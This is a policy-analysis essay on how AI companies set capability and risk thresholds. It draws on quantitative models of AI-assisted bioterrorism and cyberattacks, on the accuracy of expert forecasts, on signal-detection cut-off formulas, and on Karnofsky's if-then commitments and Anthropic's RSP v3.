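Suppose 10 groups a year attempt an attack (*N*). Half of them make a workable plan, one in 1,000 of those succeeds in the laboratory, and a fifth of those manage to release the result. A release kills 100,000 people (*H*). Expected deaths are then 10 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 100,000 = 100 per year. The company sets its limit at 500, and its model helps only with laboratory work. The limit is reached when

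$$p_{\text{lab}}=\frac{500}{10\times 0.5\times 0.2\times 100{,}000}=0.005$$

A model therefore reaches the threshold if it raises laboratory success from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, a fivefold increase. But the company doesn't know how many groups make an attempt each year, so it has to ask experts. The table shows what happens if their estimate is wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction.

| Attempts per year | Laboratory success rate at which the limit is reached | How much help a model could give |
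|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 percent | It could multiply the success rate by 50 |
| **10** | 0.5 percent | It could multiply the success rate by five |
| **100** | 0.05 percent | None, because the risk is over the limit without AI |

A tenfold error in the death toll would move the threshold just as far. A company could avoid some of this error by limiting the relative increase in risk. If a model may at most double the risk, the number of attempts and the death toll cancel out, and the threshold is a doubling of the laboratory success rate. But doubling a risk of one death a year is very different from doubling a risk of 10,000, so the company would still need to know the absolute risk to judge whether its limit made sense. The number of attempts also doesn't cancel out if the prospect of AI help persuades more people to try.

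Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but not to determine them, and continue to base decisions mainly on capability. They still see a benefit in choosing the risk limit in advance, because a company will then find it harder to persuade itself that whatever risk its new model poses must be acceptable. But they warn that a limit on estimated risk gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. In the example, a company that wanted to release a model could make its threshold 10 times laxer by assuming one attempt a year instead of 10.

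### A model of biological attacks

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a calculation of this kind with real evidence. It covers one scenario, in which a person or a group of up to five engineers a virus and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model has six inputs:

- the number of people at each level of training
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
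- the share of those who could get what they need without being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of people it would kill

Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers draw up satisfactory plans. The estimated chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15 to 1.0 percent a year, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Righetti values this harm at about $100 billion and considers it enough to count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's framework. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent.

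The uncertainty is much larger than the change. Righetti's 90 percent range runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without the AI help and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it. A limit of 1 percent a year falls inside both ranges, so a company that had set that limit couldn't tell whether the risk was too high in either case. The relative increase is less uncertain, partly because several of the most doubtful inputs are the same with and without AI. The risk becomes about seven times as high by Righetti's figures and about six times by the reviewers'. However, the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis, so their estimate was not independent.

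Where direct evidence was missing, Righetti looked for comparable events. To estimate how many attackers would avoid being stopped, Righetti used 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War, two of which injured or killed the target, and 23 sophisticated heists, 18 of which succeeded. These gave a lower bound of 6 percent and an upper bound of 78 percent. Both comparisons are reasonable, but choosing them, and choosing a figure between the two bounds, requires judgment.

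The share of people who would try is even harder to estimate. Past cases involving unconventional weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate presidents suggests about 0.1 per million people. Specialists and forecasters in a survey gave estimates from 0.01 to 100 per million science graduates, though Righetti suspects that some had misunderstood the question. The model uses 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may also miss most attempts. They contain about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number was above 10 a year.

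If a company derived its threshold from this model, the hundredfold range for intent alone would change the result by about as much as the full range in the table above.

### What hacking exercises mean for real attacks

Two studies by the research organization SaferAI address an earlier step, estimating an attacker's chance of success from a model's test scores. The first, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), asked cybersecurity experts about a criminal group that has gained access to a large company's systems. The experts were told to assume that, without AI, the group has a 25 percent chance of creating and deploying malware that works. They then saw five exercises from Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five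 and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if its AI model could solve that exercise but none harder.

The researchers invited 20 experts. Seven finished, and the researchers excluded two for misinterpreting the question, which left three experts in one discussion group and two in another. On the easiest exercise, everyone's final answer was between 25 and 30 percent. On the hardest, the first group answered 70, 70 and 75 percent, while both members of the second answered 38 percent.

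The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. The second group thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, unlike the messy work of building real malware. Discussion seems to have brought estimates within each group closer together. One expert in the first group put the chance for the fourth exercise at 40 percent, then raised it to 55 after talking with colleagues who had said 55 and 60.

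Suppose a company considers a 50 percent chance of success too high. The first group's average estimate was 39 percent for a model that can solve the third exercise and 58 percent for one that can solve the fourth, so a model would cross the limit when it could solve the fourth. The second group's estimates stay below the limit even for a model that can solve all five. The question specified the model's abilities, so the experts disagreed about how the exercises relate to crime, and a larger collection of similar exercises would not settle that. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies instead, because they measure something closer to the attack.

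SaferAI's second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. One scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, required about 50 estimates from each expert, so they estimated only that one. For the other eight, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to answer as five different experts. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

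In the ransomware scenario, the AI model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than 10 times as large. In two of the other scenarios, the calculated risk fell when attackers used current AI. The researchers attribute this partly to the AI model's estimates that such tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to its tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

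Small errors matter because the model multiplies many factors, 10 of them in the ransomware scenario. If an expert sets each factor 20 percent too low, the product is only about a ninth of the true value. If the errors are the same size but equally likely to go in either direction, they partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about two. Consistent bias therefore distorts a long chain of estimates much more than random error does. For example, doctors' estimates made Leaper's diagnostic program less accurate in 1972.

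Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present, and present them as a starting point for criticism.

### How accurate have the experts been?

Forecasts of rare disasters are very hard to check. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons at 50 percent over the next five years. Neither an attack nor the absence of one could have shown that single forecast to be wrong. Small probabilities are no easier to check, since by the rule of three, ruling out a 3 percent annual risk of an epidemic would take about a century without one.

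Researchers can still test the same experts on questions that can be answered sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. It was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell to 0.4 percent if there were also safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

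Most of the experts expected AI to gain the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also gained a second ability on the list, answering long questions about biological threats.

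The forecasts for the laboratory trial erred in the opposite direction. Experts expected AI to reach the test scores years later than it did, but they were too quick to assume that it would be useful in laboratory work. A company couldn't correct both errors by shifting every expert estimate in the same direction, because the right correction depends on the kind of question.

The two surveys also cast doubt on conditional estimates, which a company needs to derive a threshold. The experts in the first study had said in effect that their estimate would be five times as high once AI matched the virologists. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after o3 had done so, and the median forecast for a very similar event in 2028 was still 0.3 percent. Most of the respondents may have been different people, and some may not have known about o3, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But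 the first group's conditional estimate did not predict well what a similar group believed once the condition was met. The rheumatologists had similar difficulty describing how they judged their own patients.

The respondents also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. The middle half of the outbreak forecasts in this second survey ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. Even among the 15 people who had predicted the laboratory results most accurately, the middle half ran from 0.01 to about 0.7 percent. When 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their forecast, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. Their new answers were closer together, but they had also seen one another's forecasts, which can produce agreement without improving accuracy.

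### Which links rest on tested theory?

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) accepted that a prediction derived from theory can beat a statistical one if the theory covers the main causes, people can measure those causes accurately, and the theory has survived serious tests. Engineers can send a probe to a planet that no probe has visited because the laws of motion meet all three conditions. This is the best defense of risk models for AI, because a threat model is also a small theory. It names the causes of a disaster and describes how they combine, and parts of it are well supported.

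Risk modeling is strongest in cybersecurity, where a tester can find out whether an attack works on a particular browser by running it, as OpenAI did with Astra, so no expert has to estimate the probability. Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps is also sound if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Murray and colleagues asked their experts for conditional probabilities of this kind, but acknowledge that treating every step as either a complete success or a complete failure is a simplification.

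Biology meets only some of the conditions. Scientists understand well how a virus grows in cells, but they don't know what share of beginners will get it to grow. Epidemiologists have good theories of how a disease spreads, but to apply them they need to know how many others each patient infects. They don't know this for a new strain, and Righetti cites a 2016 review which concluded that animal studies could not reliably supply the number.

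No tested theory predicts how many people will decide to start an epidemic or how many criminals will adopt a new tool. People also adapt, whereas a planet's orbit doesn't change in response to what astronomers publish. Murray and colleagues give the example of a ransomware group that used to both encrypt and steal its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. A model fitted to the group's old methods would need revision.

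Risk models multiply the probabilities of each link in a chain of events, so a precise estimate for one link does little to improve the total if another could be wrong by a factor of 10 or more. The Reactor Safety Study's risk estimate may have been dozens of times too low, even though the study had far better records to draw on than AI developers do.

The total matters less if the threshold depends mainly on a strong link. A company can decide that a model able to break into well-protected systems without human help needs stronger safeguards, and check that ability directly. It still has to assume that many people would misuse such a model, but cybercrime is common enough to make this safe to assume, even though criminals and victims conceal much of it. The same assumption is far weaker for biological weapons, because hardly anyone has tried to cause an epidemic. Risk models can therefore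 replace outcome data to a greater extent in cybersecurity than in biology, where most companies set their first thresholds.

### Are rough numbers better than none?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, has called on AI laboratories to put numbers on their beliefs about the danger. The usual objection is that numbers look more precise than the opinions behind them. Righetti's table gives the yearly risk with AI help as 1.05 percent, with a range of 0.15 to 12.75 percent. If a company's executives or a newspaper repeat only the first figure, readers will think someone has measured it.

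The objection is a good reason to publish the range of estimates, but it only weakly supports returning to verbal ratings. Two of Parry's respondents could both have called the risk of an outbreak "low" while one meant 0.005 percent and the other 1 percent, without anyone noticing that they disagreed. When the two groups in SaferAI's first study gave estimates of 38 and 70 percent, the researchers could ask why, and found that the groups disagreed about how closely hacking exercises resemble real crime. Numerical estimates can also be scored later. The Forecasting Research Institute could not have shown that its experts were wrong about the virology test if they had not given dates.

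A developer that says its threshold keeps risk acceptably low should therefore publish each input, with a range and a source, so that outsiders can substitute their own. Righetti has put the biological model online as a calculator that lets them do this. In the invented example at the start of this section, the company would have to report that its threshold lies somewhere between a fiftyfold increase in laboratory success and a point that the world had already passed. Publishing such a wide range would be embarrassing, but it would show the company what to find out next. Another biology test would hardly narrow the range, because the uncertainty is about how many people try. Righetti suggests that government agencies may be better placed to reduce that uncertainty because they have access to private information.

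## Can data alone decide where a threshold should lie?

Suppose government agencies filled the gaps in Righetti's model, and a developer could calculate the exact probability that each of its AI models would cause a catastrophe. The developer could then rank the models by danger, but it would still have to decide how high a probability calls for stronger safeguards, and it could not find that threshold in any record of past attacks.

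Meehl's successors mostly tested how well rules rank cases. Choosing a cut-off also requires the base rate and a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Ranking cases and choosing a cut-off

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives a simplified example using glaucoma, an eye disease that often raises the pressure in the eye. In the example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either, so any cut-off in that range leads to some mistakes. A better measurement would make the two ranges overlap less, but moving the cut-off only trades missed cases against false alarms.

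In their mammography example, a radiologist using a strict cut-off finds 80 percent of cancers and raises a false alarm for 20 percent of healthy women. An equally skilled radiologist using a lenient cut-off finds 95 percent of cancers but raises a false alarm for 50 percent of healthy women. If 10,000 women come for general screening and 3 percent have cancer, the lenient cut-off finds 45 more cancers and causes 2,910 more false alarms, or about 65 for each extra cancer found. In a hospital that sees women with symptoms, where 33 percent might have cancer, it causes only about four more false alarms for each extra cancer found.

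Researchers can calculate both figures from outcome data, but the data alone can't settle whether 65 false alarms are too many, because that depends on how bad an unnecessary biopsy is compared with a missed tumor.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

A year after Meehl's book appeared, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* that a test is efficient only if people make more correct decisions with it than they could from the base rate alone. They thought that most tests in the clinical literature were difficult or impossible to evaluate this way.

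An invented example shows how demanding their standard is. Of 10,000 people, 1 percent have a condition. A test flags 90 percent of the people who have it and clears 90 percent of those who don't. It flags 90 of the 100 people with the condition but also 990 of the 9,900 without it, so only about 8 percent of its 1,080 alarms are correct. The test is right 90 percent of the time, while always answering "no" would be right 99 percent of the time. The test would be right more often than always answering "no" only if more than 10 percent of people had the condition.

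Always saying "no" misses everyone who is ill. It ranks best by total correct decisions only because a missed case and a false alarm count as equally bad, which is why Swets and colleagues consider that total a poor goal.

The Federal Aviation Administration once considered a detector for plastic explosives. Its accuracy seemed respectable, as it detected 95 percent of bombs and flagged 5 percent of harmless bags. But bombs are so rare that, by one estimate, it would have raised five million false alarms for every bomb it found. If searching a bag by hand cost $10, finding each bomb would cost $50 million. That could still be worth paying, since one bomb can kill several hundred people.

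False alarms cause other problems besides unnecessary searches. Pilots who hear too many false warnings may respond slowly to a real one, and officials have asked whether one true alarm in 20 is enough to keep them alert. The aviation agency once ordered airlines to shut down their collision-warning devices because the devices badly distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. An AI company could have a similar problem if it announced a dangerous model every few months and nothing ever happened.

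### A cut-off from costs

A simple calculation shows how costs determine the cut-off. Let *p* be the probability that a model causes a catastrophe if the company adds no safeguards, and *L* the loss if it does. The safeguards cost *C* and avert a share *r* of the loss. Without them, the expected loss is *pL*. With them, it falls to (1 − *r*)*pL*, but the company has spent *C*. The safeguards are worth their cost if

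$$C+(1-r)\,pL<pL\quad\Rightarrow\quad p>\frac{C}{rL}$$

If the safeguards cost $100 million and would avert half of a $1 trillion loss, they are worth adding when the risk of that loss is above 1 in 5,000 ($100 million ÷ $500 billion). A company that knew a model's risk was 1 in 1,000 should therefore add them, although the model would probably never have caused a catastrophe. Over 5,000 such models, the safeguards would cost $500 billion and avert about $2.5 trillion in losses, even though only five of the models, on average, would have caused a catastrophe without them.

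The same costs reverse the conclusion of the earlier example. Suppose 1 percent of models would cause a $1 trillion catastrophe without safeguards, and a company has a test that correctly classifies 90 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of harmless ones. An alarm raises the probability of catastrophe to 8 percent, and an all-clear lowers it to about 1 in 900. Both probabilities are above 1 in 5,000, so the company should add safeguards whatever the result. If it counted all mistakes equally, it would never add them, even though the evidence about the models would be the same.

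The test becomes useful when the base rate is lower. If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, a model that triggers an alarm has about a 1 in 110 chance of being dangerous, and a model with a clear result has about a 1 in 9,000 chance. The company should then follow the test, even though more than 99 percent of its alarms will be false.

Swets and colleagues give a more general formula, which researchers in signal detection derived in 1954. It sets the cut-off on the strength of the evidence, *S*, which is how many times as likely a test result is for a dangerous case as for a harmless one. If *b* is the base rate of dangerous cases, the best cut-off is

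$$S=\frac{1-b}{b}\times\frac{\text{value of being right about a harmless case}}{\text{value of being right about a dangerous case}}$$

Each value is the benefit of the right decision plus the cost of the wrong one. In the AI example, being right about a harmless model saves $100 million, and being right about a dangerous one saves $499.9 billion (half the loss, minus the cost of the safeguards). With a base rate of 1 percent, *S* is about 0.02, so the company should act even on a result that a harmless model is up to 50 times as likely to produce as a dangerous one. The rule *p* > *C*/(*rL*) is a special case of this formula.

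Commercial weather forecasters have used the formula for decades. But Swets and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely evaluated methods of choosing a cut-off, so the case for the formula rests mostly on its logic rather than on a body of evidence like the 136 studies of mechanical prediction.

### Facts and values in the formula

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of AI companies' safety policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025, has proposed much the same test in words. His *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) argues that safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying AI's benefits. He looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. For comparison, his earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment,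 *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), cites an estimate that COVID-19 would reduce economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024.

The table shows how much the cut-off depends on these figures, assuming safeguards avert half the loss. The last column could represent a long delay to a valuable product.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Cut-off if safeguards cost $100 million | Cut-off if safeguards cost $10 billion |
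|---|---|---|
| **$10 billion** | 1 in 50 | None, because safeguards cost more than they could save |
| **$100 billion** | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 |
| **$1 trillion** | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| **$13.8 trillion** | 1 in 69,000 | 1 in 690 |

If safeguards require almost no money or effort, the cut-off is close to zero, and a company should use them on every model without waiting for a threshold. Karnofsky likewise reserves thresholds for threats that require difficult or expensive safeguards.

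Data can supply some of the inputs. A company can measure what its classifiers cost to run and test how often people get around them. But putting a single figure on *L* requires someone to decide how many dollars a death is worth, and *C* requires a similar decision about a medical discovery that comes a year late. The formula also treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion. Many people would pay more than $1 billion to remove that chance, because a country might not recover from the larger loss, and no outcome data could show that they were mistaken.

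Experts who agree on the probability can still disagree about what to do. Swets and colleagues cite a survey of medical directors at AIDS counseling and testing centers, from a time when the disease was usually fatal. A quarter of the directors would discuss reduced life expectancy with a patient whose probability of infection was above 15 percent, while half would wait until it was at least 95 percent. More patient records would not have resolved this disagreement, because the survey question already specified the probability.

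Even an AI company with perfect outcome data would need people to choose the cut-off. An actuary can let a computer program pick the cut-off that gives the most correct decisions, but the actuary has then decided, perhaps without noticing, that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. It is therefore not a fault in itself that experts chose the cut-off in an AI threshold. The criticism of expert-written thresholds applies to the experts' assumptions about *p* and *r*, which are predictions.

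This defense doesn't show that the right experts chose the cut-off. A virologist may know better than anyone which laboratory steps beginners fail at, but that knowledge doesn't qualify him to decide how much risk of an epidemic other people should accept.

Swets and colleagues argue that "any threshold implies some cost-benefit structure," whether or not anyone has written it down, and the formula can reveal it. If a company would spend $100 million on safeguards that avert half the loss from a catastrophe, but only once the risk reached 1 in 10, it would be valuing the full loss at just $2 billion. Few companies would defend that figure in public. They can avoid having to defend one by promising to act when a model gives "significant" help, because nobody can calculate a dollar figure from that word.

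### Whose costs count

Medicine has a precedent for companies choosing cut-offs that affect the public. In the 1980s, the manufacturers of HIV blood tests chose the level at which a result counted as positive, and American regulators approved the tests. Swets and colleagues found no published reasons for the levels. Two of the tests were equally good at telling infected from uninfected blood, but their manufacturers set them differently. One found 95 percent of infections with a false-alarm rate of 17 percent, while the other found 92 percent with a rate of 5 percent.

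The manufacturers had chosen these levels for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. Clinics later used the same levels to diagnose people. The levels were also the same for low-risk blood donors, of whom about 30 in 100,000 were infected, and visitors to methadone clinics, of whom about 45,000 in 100,000 were. If each kind of mistake did the same harm in both groups, the best value of *S* would have been about 3,000 for the donors and about 1 for the clinic visitors. A drug company turned down an offer of software that would have let doctors calculate a suitable level for their own patients.

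An AI developer also chooses a cut-off for other people, and it has a stronger reason to choose a lax one. It pays for safeguards and delays, while strangers would bear most of the damage from an epidemic. Its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $50 billion counted only its own possible loss, it would calculate a cut-off of $100 million ÷ $25 billion, or 1 in 250, instead of 1 in 5,000. It could therefore tolerate 20 times as much risk as a public agency, even if it used the same evidence and made no errors in reasoning.

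A company could also be too cautious. Customers and patients may gain much more from a new model than the company can charge them, so if it counted only its lost sales, it would underestimate what they lose from a delay. But a developer has to give up a great deal of money to be that cautious, whereas laxness is profitable until something goes wrong.

Karnofsky calls for input from the general public because of the value judgments involved, and the Frontier Model Forum says that setting limits on risk involves "normative tradeoffs" that a wide range of people should discuss. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors," including their home governments where appropriate, and to explain how they decided on them. In December 2024, Karnofsky noted that the companies had so far published thresholds without explaining their method.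 He did not mean this as a criticism, since thorough research could have taken years. That reason is weaker for later versions of a policy than for the first.

A government could set *L* and the acceptable risk, and leave companies to estimate *p* for their own models. That would separate the value judgment from the prediction, but a company could still avoid the cut-off by estimating a low *p*.

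### Thresholds as promises

Karnofsky's main argument for thresholds doesn't depend on their accuracy. He calls them *if-then commitments*, because a company promises in advance what it will do if a model has a certain capability. In his example, the capability is giving a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Karnofsky didn't fit any of these numbers to data.

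First, he expects the promise to help companies prepare. A company that thinks its models will reach the threshold in two years can work out how many people it needs to hire now. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Anthropic said several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its ASL-3 safeguards. The promise also gives test designers something definite to test for and outside auditors something to check. Regulators can later adopt whatever has worked. People who disagree about whether the danger is near can support the same promise, because those who think the danger is remote expect the promise to require little more than some testing.

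Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, argues that releasing risk policies early and improving them may be the best hope of reducing risk quickly enough. On this view, a rough threshold now is better than an exact one later. This is a good argument for having a written threshold, but it does not make the threshold more likely to be in the right place.

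Karnofsky gained some evidence about how such promises work from more than a year at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the company's new policy, Karnofsky (2026) credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Besides research, this required engineers to build the classifiers into the company's products, other staff to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who offered the models on their own platforms to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky believes that these people, who had other priorities, would not have managed it without a public goal. He may be right, but he helped invent these policies, and we cannot observe what Anthropic would have done without one.

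He is much less sure that the goal deserved so much effort. He says the security requirements led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of its models, particularly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. The company may have neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. The promise made people work hard on the goal it set, as a promise should, but if that goal was the wrong one, their hard work made the mistake worse.

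A promise to act on a prediction can also distort the prediction. Karnofsky writes that the next level of safeguards was so far from achievable that declaring a model had crossed the threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop development, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable determinations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, likewise reports that the serious consequences of crossing a threshold gave the company an incentive not to declare it. A parole table doesn't have this problem, because the clerk who adds up a prisoner's points loses nothing if the total is high.

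Karnofsky concludes that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. That is sensible advice for a goal, but it can put a threshold in a different place from the cost formula. The risk from a model becomes unacceptable at the same point whether or not the company can do anything about it, so a threshold moved to where the company can meet the requirements no longer marks that point.

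In 2026, Anthropic separated its safety goals from its assessment of risk. It now publishes a list of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments" but public goals on which it will openly grade itself, and it assesses risk in its Risk Reports. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest because an unwelcome conclusion no longer has such severe consequences. But if a list of goals can make a company prepare just as well as capability thresholds can, preparation is a weak reason to have thresholds.

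A promise is also worth less if the company can withdraw it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far Anthropic broke its promises when it gave up its pledge to pause. A commenter on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always told him to hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment. Karnofsky says he never saw the policy as a binding promise to stop unilaterally, and that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change it. Both accounts can be true, which is a problem because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise if they and the company disagree about whether it made one.

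Even when everyone understands a company's promise, auditors can confirm only that the company tested its model and added the safeguards on time. A company that did both will pass even if its threshold is much too lax. Karnofsky accepted in 2024 that whether any such commitment is wise depends on the details of the risk, and that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

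How much a misplaced threshold matters depends partly on what it triggers. Strong protection against theft is useful whether a stolen model would be most dangerous in the hands of terrorists, criminals or a foreign army, so a company that prepared for the wrong one could still use some of its work. A classifier that blocks questions about growing viruses is less adaptable, and the company would have to start again if the real danger turned out to be attacks on power grids.
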